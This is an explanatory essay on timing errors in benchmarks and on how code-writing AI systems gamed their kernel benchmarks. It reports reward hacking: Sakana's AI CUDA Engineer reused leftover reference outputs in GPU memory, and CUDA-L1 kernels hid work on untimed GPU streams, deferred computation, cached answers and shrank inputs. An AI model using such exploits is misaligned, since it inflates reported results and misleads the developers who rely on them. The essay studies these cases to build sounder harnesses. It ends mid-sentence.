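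Kalibera and Jones also prefer reporting a confidence interval for the speedup to running a significance test. With enough runs, even a negligible difference will be significant in a t-test, whereas an interval shows how large the difference might be. The interval has to allow for error in both runtimes. If two programs have similar speeds and the tester knows each average runtime to within 1 percent, the speedup is uncertain by about 1.4 percent.

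### A worked example

Suppose a tester times an old and a new program in ten randomly chosen setups, running each program five times per setup. The table gives invented averages in milliseconds. Within each setup, each program's five runs have a standard deviation of 1 millisecond.

| Setup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 102 | 99 | 101 | 97 | 103 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 100 |
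| New program | 96 | 101 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 98.5 |
| Time saved | 6 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The wrong analysis treats the data as 50 independent runs of each program. The standard deviation over all 50 runs is 1.97 milliseconds for the old program and 2.08 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is √(1.97²/50 + 2.08²/50), or 0.41 milliseconds, and the 95 percent interval for the time saved is 1.5 ± 0.8 milliseconds. The interval excludes zero, and a t-test gives a p-value below 0.001.

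But the five runs in a setup share that setup's bias, so they are not independent. The correct analysis uses only the ten values in the bottom row. Their standard deviation is 3.03 milliseconds, which gives a standard error of 3.03/√10, or 0.96. With ten values, t is 2.26, and the interval is 1.5 ± 2.2 milliseconds. The new program could be anywhere from 3.7 milliseconds faster to 0.7 slower, so the data do not show that it is faster.

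More runs in the same ten setups would hardly narrow the interval. Even unlimited runs would shrink it only to about ±2.1. Using 40 setups, with one run of each program in each, would shrink it to about ±1.0 and take fewer runs in total.

### Programs that never settle

Testers usually discard a program's first measurements as warm-up and assume its speed is steady afterwards. Georges and colleagues suggest waiting until the standard deviation of the last few measurements falls below 1 or 2 percent of their average. Kalibera and Jones ran DaCapo programs 300 times per launch and found that many never settled. Some drifted, some suddenly changed speed, and some alternated between a fast and a slow time. Automatic rules for ending warm-up could select different parts of such a series in different launches, which changed results by tens of percent. Kalibera and Jones advise plotting the measurements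 and judging by eye where warm-up ends. If a program never settles, they use the same repetition from each launch.

*Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold* (2016) tests the assumption more systematically, using small, deterministic programs on common virtual machines. The researchers looked for changepoints, moments when a program's typical speed shifts. On each of three computers, at most 43.5 percent of the combinations of program and virtual machine consistently reached a steady state of peak performance. *More Evidence for Problems in VM Warmup* describes a later paper by another team that also found warm-up problems.

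Compiled programs are usually steadier. Kalibera and Jones found no trend in repeated runs of the SPEC integer programs on a Core i7, but on an older Core 2, mcf became slower over at least 20 runs and gobmk became faster.

### State carried from one trial to the next

One trial can leave the cache full, the disk rearranged or the processor hot for the next. If program A always runs before program B, every comparison includes this effect. In *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues measured how much order matters on about 1,700 servers over nine months. They ran 25 benchmarks in various configurations, using either a fixed order or a new random order, and restarted the server before each series. Order significantly affected 87 percent of the 1,198 memory configurations. Across the whole study, it could shift a result by 50 percent or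 more and might have changed the conclusion in 72 percent of cases. They also examined the published code of 56 systems papers and found none that randomized the order of trials.

Random ordering spreads these effects over all the programs, so they become noise but do not disappear. In one file-system test, the median score in the fixed order was 119,000, with an interval of 117,000 to 120,000 that described only that order. In random order, the median was about 17 percent lower, and the interval widened to between 74,000 and 121,000. This case rests on ten series of each kind, and its p-value of 0.028 would not pass the correction for multiple comparisons that Duplyakin and colleagues apply to their main data.

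### Minimum, median and mean

A tester also has to reduce many runtimes to one number. *Comparing performance measurements* (2019) presents the case for using the minimum. A run takes the time the program needs plus any delays, such as waiting for a file or for the operating system to run something else. Delays can only add time, so the fastest run should be closest to the time the program needs.

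Taking the minimum works best for short, deterministic programs. *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?* warns that it can be very misleading for anything larger, because modern software and hardware contain many sources of variation. The fastest run may be fast because of a lucky memory layout or JIT decision, not because it avoided delays. The minimum also favours programs with more variable runtimes. If two programs have normally distributed runtimes averaging 100 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 milliseconds, the fastest of 30 runs will typically be about 98 milliseconds for the first and 90 for the second.

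Georges and colleagues compared five garbage collectors, the parts of a virtual machine that reclaim unused memory. One collector, SemiSpace, clearly beat another, GenCopy, when each was judged by the best of 30 runs, but their averages were very close. SemiSpace's apparent lead came from at least one unusually good run.

A few extreme runs hardly affect the median. For 50 independent runs, the 18th and 33rd fastest times form a confidence interval of at least 95 percent for the median, without assuming a normal distribution. But the median leaves out delays that occur in fewer than half of the runs. Suppose a program takes 90 milliseconds in nine runs out of ten, and 190 in the tenth because it cleans up its memory. Its minimum and median are both 90, and its mean is 100. A program that always takes 95 milliseconds looks worse by minimum and median but finishes a long series of tasks sooner.

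The mean is therefore the right summary when total machine time matters, though a single unrelated interruption can distort it. Georges and colleagues recommend discarding an outlier if an outside disturbance caused it. That requires finding the cause, because a slow run may be part of the program's normal behaviour.

### Instruction counts and simulated cycles

Some developers avoid much of the timing problem by counting the instructions a program executes. In *What is perf.rust-lang.org measuring and why is "instructions:u" the default?*, a contributor to a discussion about the Rust performance tracker calls wall time "the ultimate metric" but says changes below 1 percent are hard to detect with it. Instruction counts vary so little that they reliably reveal changes of 0.3 percent, and the contributor considers them a good proxy for runtime.

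Instruction counts don't measure how long each instruction takes. The small loop from 2009 executed the same instructions whether or not its loads had to wait, so its count would have stayed the same while its runtime rose sharply. Counting instructions removes a bias when the delay comes from accidental memory layout, but it also hides real improvements. A program that processes a large table in pieces small enough for the cache may execute more instructions and still finish much sooner. *Sandmark Nightly Service now reports Instructions Retired along with Time* explains that Sandmark, a benchmarking service for the OCaml language, publishes both numbers because processors execute the same instructions at different rates.

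A simulator can go further and estimate processor cycles, including the time spent waiting for memory. Its results are repeatable, but it reproduces only the features its programmers included. *Benchmarking Crimes*, a list of common errors in systems papers, includes benchmarking a simulated system. Simulated results also depend on layout, as they did in 2009. Curtsinger and Berger cite Alameldeen and Wood, who dealt with similar sensitivities in simulators by adding random variation.

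## How training and search turn a timing difference into learned behaviour

In training or search, thousands of runtime measurements determine what kind of program an agent writes next. Some timing errors cancel out over those measurements, and others add up.

### Three parts of a measured time

The measured time of a program p in a setup s has three parts:

measured time = t(p) + b(p, s) + e.

The true time t(p) is the average running time of program p over all the setups in which people will use it. The setup term b(p, s) is how much slower or faster p runs in setup s than on average. The noise e changes from run to run and averages to zero.

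Suppose programs A and B both have a true time of 100 milliseconds, but B's memory layout suits the test machine and saves 2 milliseconds there. Single runs have a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. If the harness times each program once, B looks faster 61 percent of the time. With 25 runs of each program this rises to 92 percent, and with 100 runs to 99.8 percent. Repetition therefore makes the harness favour B's layout more reliably. If the harness instead uses a new random setup for every run, B's layout helps in some setups and hurts in others, and B wins only about half the time.

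Randomization removes only errors that vary between setups. It can't correct a timer that misses part of the work in every memory layout. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains a model to write GPU kernels. To reduce noise, the system reserves a GPU for each measurement, times each candidate for 30 minutes, and rechecks unusually large speedups on another GPU. These steps don't catch a loophole that gives the same false speedup in every round and on every GPU, and 82 of 250 kernels in the initial implementation exploited one.

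### What noise does to a training run

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. The model samples a program y, which it produces with probability π(y), and training adjusts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

advantage × ∇ log π(y).

The gradient ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make program y more likely. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of several samples. Training makes programs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

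For simplicity, let the reward be the negative of the measured time. Random noise then changes the size of each update, but it is as likely to favour one program as another, so its average effect is zero, though training needs more samples. If the setup s is fixed, the setup term b(p, s) depends only on the program and does not average out. The average update therefore points toward programs with a low t(p) + b(p, s), and the algorithm cannot separate the two terms.

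In practice, runtime rewards are usually not proportional to time, so noise can slightly shift the average reward. Speedup divides by the measured runtime, so a measurement that is too short raises it more than one that is too long by the same amount lowers it. A program with a true speedup of 1 and 20 percent noise has an average measured speedup of about 1.04. A model could therefore gain slightly by writing programs with erratic runtimes, though with 5 percent noise the advantage is only about 0.25 percent.

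Most experiments on faulty rewards have used pass/fail checkers, not timers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and find that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5 to 72 percent when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were wrong, and to 76 percent when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30 percent were wrong.

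Systematic errors, which depend on what the model writes, can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy was 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly" instead, the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent.

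A layout advantage in a fixed setup is a systematic error in this sense, and it is persistent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines similarly persistent errors in an existing set of code tests, which wrongly accept certain solutions to certain tasks every time. But a false pass earns the full reward, while a good layout earns a few percent.

It is also unclear whether purely random rewards are harmless. Many training algorithms clip updates, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. Some researchers think clipping lets even random rewards strengthen answers the model already prefers, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings as conflicting. If clipping does have this effect, noise could reinforce a model's existing habits, but the model still couldn't learn from it which layout suits the test machine.

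### How GRPO enlarges small differences

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

The division puts every group on the same scale. Suppose a group has eight kernels, seven with a speedup of 1.00 and one with 2.00. The fast kernel gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. If the fast kernel had measured 1.01, the advantages would be the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, derives this result for a gap of any size. It also notes that when the gaps are no larger than the measurement error, the advantages are just as large but chance determines their sign.

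If all eight kernels are equally good, noise is equally likely to make any of them look fastest, so noise alone does not train the model to exploit an artifact under GRPO, though it does waste updates. A larger problem is that GRPO rewards a repeatable 1 percent advantage from the benchmark setup as strongly as a doubling of speed when the other kernels in the group have similar timings.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) observed such wasted updates in other tasks. They sorted prompts by reward variance and found that those with almost no variance still produced substantial updates with little useful information. Training only on the prompts with the most variance improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution. This method is less suitable for rewards based on runtime, because noisy timing also raises the variance and can make an uninformative task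 look useful.

Other variants of GRPO treat the spread differently. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal. DAPO's rule works for pass/fail rewards, where ties are common, but it almost never applies to timing rewards because two measured times are almost never identical. Rounding can create some ties. Li and colleagues round speedups toward 1 at two decimal places, so 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.

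*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that the division also has advantages, making updates less variable and training more stable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats the reward as true quality plus noise and concludes that dividing helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together. Runtimes of similar programs are often noisy and close together. Chambon and colleagues left out the division when they trained on execution time, partly to avoid giving a single timing fluctuation too much weight.

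### How keep-the-best search rewards luck

A search that keeps the fastest of many candidates favours those whose measured times were low by chance. Suppose it times 100 identical programs once each, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 5 percent of the mean runtime. The lowest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner appears to take 12.5 percent less time, a speedup of 1/0.875, or 1.14. The best of four would appear to take about 5 percent less time, and the best of 16 about 9 percent less. Real runtimes usually vary less on the fast side than on the slow side, so the effect is often smaller.

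This is an example of the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-looking candidate to be worse than it looks. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for it. If the candidates' true differences have a standard deviation of s, and independent errors have a standard deviation of e, the real share of the winner's apparent lead is on average

s² ÷ (s² + e²).

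The same reasoning applies when a setup term is included. The table shows the expected result of choosing the best of 100 candidates when their true times vary by 2 percent, their layout effects vary by another 2 percent, and single runs have 5 percent noise. These figures are invented, but layout effects of this size are plausible, since link order alone moved perlbench's speedup from 0.92 to 1.10 in the 2009 experiments. All figures are percentages of runtime saved.

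| Measurement of each candidate | Apparent gain | Real gain | Gain from layout | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 14.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| 100 runs in one setup | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 runs, each in a new random setup | 5.2 | 4.8 | under 0.1 | 0.3 |

With 100 runs in one setup, the search finds twice as much real improvement as with a single run, but also twice as much layout advantage. Spreading the 100 runs over random setups removes nearly all of the layout advantage and further increases the real improvement, because layout no longer influences the choice.

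Timing the winning program again exposes a lucky measurement, because nothing in the program caused it. But a favourable layout comes from the code itself, so the gain reappears when the program is timed again in the same setup, and later versions can inherit it.

Hu and Tang studied repeated selection by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. Every round used the same questions, much like a runtime search with a fixed setup. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unseen questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The equivalent for a runtime search is to time the original and final programs again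 in setups that the search never used.

Fresh measurements in every round don't fully protect a search from noise either. With 5 percent noise and one run per program, a change that makes a program 1 percent slower looks like an improvement 44 percent of the time. Hu and Tang show that if all proposals are slightly harmful, a search that accepts every apparent improvement produces steadily worse programs while recording a gain at each step.

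### When an agent can learn an artifact

An agent is likely to learn to exploit a benchmark artifact when its code can influence the artifact, the artifact recurs, the benefit exceeds the noise that remains after averaging, and the artifact is easier to find than a real gain of similar size.

The harness sets the environment size and link order, but an agent can produce similar effects from inside the program. Adding a local array moves other data on the stack, and reordering the functions in a source file moves code. A program has little influence over other sources of timing variation, such as the room's temperature or the order in which the harness runs its tests.

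An intermittent artifact is harder to learn. One faulty checker from Egashira and colleagues rewarded its trigger only half the time, and the model did not exploit it. Linux's address randomization similarly makes an exact stack position hard to exploit, though an advantage from function order can persist.

Training averages out some of the measurement noise. Suppose a trick saves 1 percent and single measurements have 5 percent noise. Nobody could see the benefit in one comparison, but over 10,000 timed programs, half of them with the trick, the standard error of the difference is only 0.1 percent. Training can therefore pick up an effect far too small for a developer to notice in individual results, provided the trick helps in the same way each time.

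How easily a model finds an artifact depends on how often it already produces the necessary code. In the arithmetic experiments, the damage grew with the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage over other answers. An artifact's advantage in a search likewise depends on which real improvements remain. Early on, a better algorithm may halve the runtime, and a 3 percent gain from layout hardly matters. Once the agent has used up the obvious improvements, that 3 percent may be the largest gain available.

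### A hypothetical search

In this invented example, an agent is trying to speed up a compression program that takes 100 milliseconds on a particular server. The harness always builds the program in the same way, keeps its memory addresses fixed and averages 100 runs, which reduces the noise to 0.1 milliseconds.

The agent first removes unnecessary copying, which reduces the runtime to 80 milliseconds. Its next few ideas fail. It then moves an error-handling function from the top of the file to the bottom, mainly to tidy up the code. This shifts the main loop by 48 bytes, so the loop spans one fewer cache block, and the runtime drops to 77.6 milliseconds. The agent notes a plausible explanation, that grouping related functions improved performance. With this success in its notes, it tries 30 more ways of ordering functions and padding data, and one of them reduces the runtime to 76.8 milliseconds.

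The harness reports a speedup of 1.30. The old and new programs average 100 and 80 milliseconds when a developer rebuilds them with many random link orders, so the real speedup is 1.25. The agent did not tamper with anything, and every measurement was accurate for the build the harness tested, but the search had begun to optimize for that build.

In a training run, a layout gain like the first one could matter even if it barely changes the reward. Under the formula of Tehrani and colleagues, a program 3 percent faster than the baseline earns 0.557 instead of 0.550. If the other seven programs in its GRPO group tie with the baseline, it still gets the full advantage of 2.47.

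### One program or many

A search on one program and one machine can exploit layout more easily than training across many programs can. In the example, the search only had to find an arrangement that happened to suit one loop. Moving an error handler to the bottom of the file would speed up some other programs and slow others down, so a model that tried it on thousands of programs would gain little on average. It could instead learn an ordinary optimization that applies generally, such as starting important loops at the beginning of a cache block.

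A timer loophole is different because the same trick works on every task, so a model can learn it from all of them at once. This may be one reason it appeared in so many of Li and colleagues' kernels.

Training on many programs does not fully protect against layout effects. A model that sees the same tasks often enough might memorize what works for each one, and Chambon and colleagues made roughly 30 passes over about 1,000 problems. An agent that can time its own code might also learn to keep rearranging a program until the timer shows an improvement, which would work on many programs even though no single arrangement does. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) bounds how far a search can inflate its score by reusing the same test conditions.

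### When layout tuning is a real optimization

A good layout saves time on the machine where it works. If a company runs one finished program on thousands of identical servers, a 3 percent gain from layout is as useful as a 3 percent gain from any other source. Some compilers record which parts of a program run most often and use that information to choose a faster layout. Mytkowicz, who led the 2009 experiments, also worked on a search for such gains. Knights, Mytkowicz and colleagues argue in *Blind Optimization for Exploiting Hardware Features* that processors are too complex for even an aggressive compiler to meet every condition for the best performance.

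The right test therefore depends on what the developer delivers. If users receive the compiled program, its internal layout is part of the product, so the test should vary only what will differ between users, such as the environment and perhaps the processor. If the agent delivers source code that others will edit and rebuild, the layout will change with the next edit or compiler update, so the test should vary the build as well.

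In *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy* (2014), Schulte, Dorn and colleagues used automatic search to find a useful layout gain. Their genetic algorithm copied, deleted and swapped lines of assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. It kept variants that passed the tests and used less energy, as estimated from runtime and hardware counters. On an AMD server, it cut the energy use of swaptions, a program that prices financial contracts, by 42 percent. Measurements at the wall socket confirmed the saving.

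Many of the edits in swaptions inserted or removed bytes of data, which moved the code that followed. Processors predict which way a program will branch, and some use the code's address to make the prediction. Schulte and colleagues believe that most of the saving came from fewer wrong predictions, with many small edits contributing. The saving also held for inputs that the search had not used, where the runtime fell by 42 percent. The researchers did not test the result in random layouts, and they caution that each optimization is valid only for the type of processor it was tuned on.

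Evolved circuits are an older example of the same problem. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip with no clock to distinguish two tones. The circuit worked, but it relied on physical properties of the chip that a designer would normally ignore. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It also performed worse in another part of the same chip.

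Thompson's circuit did its intended task on the hardware where it evolved, but the accidental radio that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002 did not do its intended task even on its original hardware.

### Direct evidence

No published experiment appears to show a language-model agent learning to exploit environment size, link order or alignment. The swaptions result is the closest precedent, but that search used random edits and selection instead of a language model, and it scored programs on estimated energy instead of runtime alone.

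*SuperCoder* (2025) describes a training setup in which this could happen. The model rewrites assembly code that gcc has already optimized at -O3, and its reward depends on the measured speedup. Writing assembly gives the model direct control over padding and alignment. But the dataset contains 8,072 different programs, so it is harder to gain from a layout that suits only one of them.

The lack of examples is weak evidence that agents don't do this. Layout gains of a few percent are small compared with the speedups agents usually report, and timer loopholes offer much more. Layout gains are also hard to spot, because a harness with a fixed setup records them as ordinary improvements. A direct test would run the same search twice, once with a fixed layout and once with random ones, then time both winners in layouts neither search had used. If the search with the fixed layout consistently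 lost more of its reported gain, after accounting for noise, it would have learned to exploit the layout.

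## GPU kernel generators that exploited the harness: AI CUDA Engineer and CUDA-L1

In 2025, two systems that write GPU kernels exploited gaps in their harnesses. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer searched for fast kernels without changing the language models it used, while CUDA-L1 trained a model on measured speedup. Both used KernelBench.

### The KernelBench tasks

KernelBench has 250 main tasks at three levels. The first level has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. The second has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can merge so that the GPU accesses memory less often. The third has 50 complete neural networks. The agent often writes its replacement in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs.

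Agents now find it harder to write fast kernels than correct ones. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an agent that writes correct kernels for all 250 tasks, but according to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), models rarely beat compiled PyTorch on operations limited by arithmetic.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the original tasks for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) and removed 45 as faulty. In some, every output lay between −0.01 and 0.01, and the harness accepted any error up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. In others, the output hardly depended on the input. One type of task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and then averaged the shares, so a list of ten numbers always gave 0.1.

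METR also ran its own agent on the benchmark, giving most models 300 attempts per task. It discarded 17 solutions that used additional GPU work queues, because its timer could not measure them. It discarded another that was far too fast, probably because the kernel had picked up the reference program's answer from leftover memory. METR published this on 14 February 2025, six days before Sakana announced results with the same problem.

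### A 150-fold speedup that was a slowdown

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes Sakana's system, in which language models first translated PyTorch code into a working CUDA kernel. An evolutionary search then proposed four new versions at a time and measured them. For each proposal, the system showed the models up to five correct earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. It also archived successful kernels and used them as examples for related tasks. A kernel with a false speedup could therefore appear as the best example to imitate, both in its own task and in others.

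The median speedup over all 250 tasks was only 1.34x. But the announcement, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 401*, described kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. The project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* listed even larger speedups, including 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices and 381x for a normalization step.

Outside programmers soon tested the published kernels. One of them timed a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150, probably the triangular multiplication, and found it three times slower than PyTorch, so the claim was too high by a factor of about 450. The kernel passed the correctness check when it ran after the reference program but failed when it ran first, which was a clue to the cause.

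PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory and reuses it for later requests, usually without erasing it. The new kernel's output may therefore be assigned a block that still holds the reference program's answer. The kernel can then skip some or all of the calculation, and its output will still contain the right answer. The harness did run a test, but it compared the reference program's answer with itself, so Clark's description of the system marking its own homework without a test is not quite accurate. Running the new kernel first or filling the free memory with meaningless values beforehand would expose the problem.

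Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana had thrown out some early results before the announcement because the system had reused PyTorch's output. In a correction quoted in his 24 February update, Sakana wrote that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, said it had made the harness more robust and promised a revised paper.

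### False kernels and weak baselines

In September 2025, Sakana's researchers ran a newer version of the search on the 200 tasks in the first two levels (Lange, Sun and colleagues, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered compromised.

One of the compromised tasks ends by applying softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. The search found a kernel that just writes this constant and runs 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its source code still contains the task's slow convolution, but nothing uses the result, so the compiler can leave it out. The kernel's output is correct for every input, so the flaw is in the task.

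Another task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary one. The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros, and does a full matrix multiplication. A kernel can instead multiply each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry. For a diagonal matrix with 1,000 rows, this takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic. The speedup on this task was 57x in Sakana's February results and 51x in the September paper. Li and colleagues present the task as a leading example of CUDA-L1's success, with a speedup of 64x.

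Any programmer would accept this improvement, and the timer measured it correctly. It is still a benchmark artifact, because most of the gain disappears against a sensibly written reference. It shows that a model can spot wasteful mathematics, but is little evidence of whether the model can write fast kernels.

The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore only partly measures cheating. Most of the 88 tasks listed as compromised are there because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified the reference code as inefficient. Some of the discarded speedups were probably real improvements on poor reference code.

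Lange, Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and times it with more than one method. Before a kernel runs on the GPU, language models check it for compilation, memory and numerical errors. This screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent in tests of forward computations. But the models were right only 73 to 82 percent of the time on the examples used to tune them, so they save machine time but don't replace the tests on the GPU.

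### The v0.1 revision

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created KernelBench, later revised the benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1* explains that dozens of tasks had taken only microseconds on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For tasks this short, much of the measured time is the fixed time needed to start a kernel. If starting takes 5 microseconds and the reference takes 13 in total, even a kernel that calculates instantly can't exceed a speedup of 2.6. The revision enlarged these tasks so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

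The group repaired, rather than removed, most of the tasks that METR had criticized, and kept some odd or redundant operations because they occur in real programs. It also added an optional test that draws inputs from several distributions, since a kernel may fail only on unusually large or strictly positive numbers.

The revision recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format used, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds but can happen at the same time, so a kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the full multiplication.

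This check works without knowledge of the exploit, but it detects only impossible times. If the reference takes 2.8 milliseconds, a false speedup of up to 20x passes. The Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends that people also read the code of any high-scoring kernel, because new exploits keep appearing after the lab blocks old ones.

### CUDA-L1 and the unwatched queue

In July 2025, Li and colleagues presented CUDA-L1. They first trained a model to write working kernels, then used reinforcement learning to make the kernels faster. They checked correctness on 1,000 random inputs because they found that five were too few.

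A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. Tasks in one stream run in order, while different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's timer placed a marker in the main stream before the kernel and another after it, then measured the time between them. The model learned to write kernels that opened extra streams and moved work to them. The second marker did not wait for this work, so the measured time did not include it.

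Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds. A new kernel also takes 10 milliseconds, but only 0.5 milliseconds of that falls between the two timing markers. The harness reports a 20x speedup, although the user waits just as long for the answer.

In the first version of CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8 percent) exploited this loophole, which made the overall speedup appear to be 18x. Li and colleagues fixed it by making the main stream wait for all the others before the timer places the second marker. They report that instructions in the prompt were not enough.

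A ban on additional streams would have been simpler but too strict, because running independent work at the same time can make a program faster. Managing streams is among the ten most common techniques in CUDA-L1's final kernels, and some of the 17 solutions that METR discarded may have been real improvements.

The exploit could spread through training in two ways. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, a high score made similar kernels more likely. Each prompt also included two earlier kernels with their scores, and the model had to explain why the better one was faster before writing an improved version. The system favored high-scoring kernels for these prompts, so it would probably have selected one with a false 20-fold speedup.

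### Delayed, cached and shrunken work

Li and colleagues describe three other exploits from early training. In the first, the program returned an object that looked like a finished result but contained only the inputs and instructions for the calculation. The calculation ran when the harness read the result to check it, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users discovered this, not the research team. Before stopping the timer, the harness now checks that the output is an ordinary array with its own memory on the right device.

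In the second, the program stored old answers and looked them up by the input's memory address. PyTorch reuses addresses, so a new input could have the same address as an old one, and the program would return the old answer. That answer should fail the correctness check, but it sometimes passed because the check allows small errors. This exploit is most likely to work on the kind of task that METR removed, where different inputs give nearly the same output. The prompt includes an instruction not to reuse results. A stronger fix is to change the input's contents between runs while keeping its address, and to use only tasks whose outputs clearly differ for different inputs.

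The third exploit was to shrink the problem. Each task specifies sizes, such as the number of examples to process at once, and some generated programs lowered them. The prompt also forbids this, but a harness can prevent it by creating the inputs itself and checking that the output has the full size.

A second model examines the code whenever the reward jumps, to catch exploits that nobody has anticipated. It receives the three most similar cases from a growing database of known exploits. This check is well suited to catching an apparent 20-fold speedup, but an exploit that adds 5 percent might never raise the reward enough to trigger it.

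With these measures in place, CUDA-L1's average speedup was 3.12 and its median 1.42. The average is much higher because of a few very large values, including the one for the diagonal matrix. The researchers trained the model with measurements from an A100 GPU and also timed the finished kernels on four other GPU types, where the median speedups ranged from 1.18 to 1.34. Most of the typical gain therefore carried over to at least some other hardware, though part of it seems specific to the A100.

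### Precise timing of the wrong interval

The same researchers took unusual care to limit measurement noise. They used dedicated GPUs, ran each test for 30 minutes, and randomized the order of the reference and new kernels in each round. Each test had between tens of thousands and a million rounds.

The harness divided the rounds into seven groups and averaged the speedup in each. If the variance of these averages exceeded 0.005 (a standard deviation of about 0.07), it discarded the measurement. Otherwise it took the median of the seven averages and rounded it toward 1. A speedup above 3, or more than twice the previous record, had to be reproduced to within 10 percent on a second GPU of the same type.

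Li and colleagues do not say whether all these steps were in place when the 82 kernels appeared. The kernel with the false 20-fold speedup would pass all of them regardless, because it hides the same work in every round and on every GPU.

The number of rounds completed in 30 minutes could have revealed it, however, because the harness waited at the end of every round for all work on the GPU to finish, including the hidden part. At the reported speed, each round would have taken 10.5 milliseconds, and about 171,000 would have fitted into 30 minutes. The rounds really took 20 milliseconds, so at most 90,000 would have fitted. Other delays between rounds also affect the count, but are unlikely to change it by a factor of two.

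Running the kernel and the reference in random order can also help catch some exploits. Sakana's kernel failed whenever it ran before the reference, so a harness that randomized the order and checked the outputs would have caught it quickly.

### Later training runs

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to revise its kernels over several turns. An incorrect kernel scores zero, and a correct one scores

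0.3 + speedup.

Under this formula, a program that calls the PyTorch reference would score 1.3, while a correct CUDA kernel that runs half as fast as the reference would score 0.8. A model that is still bad at writing kernels therefore earns a higher reward by calling the reference than by writing its own kernel. To prevent this, Baronio and colleagues reject answers that do not do the work in CUDA, and they check for other known exploits before timing anything.

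A small 7-billion-parameter model still exploited the reward and failed to learn the task. Training worked with QwQ-32B, which could already write some correct kernels. On 100 test tasks, judged by the best of 16 attempts, training raised the share of correct kernels from 56 to 82 percent and the average speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. Giving partial credit for code that merely compiled had led the model to produce more code that compiled but did not work.

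Dr. Kernel, a training system from 2026, also tries to prevent lazy optimization, in which a model rewrites a trivial part of the task and leaves the slow part to PyTorch. Its reward depends partly on the share of runtime spent in kernels the model wrote, which reduces the incentive to write kernels that contribute almost nothing.

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, penalize unstable runtimes. For a correct kernel, the part of their reward that comes from timing is

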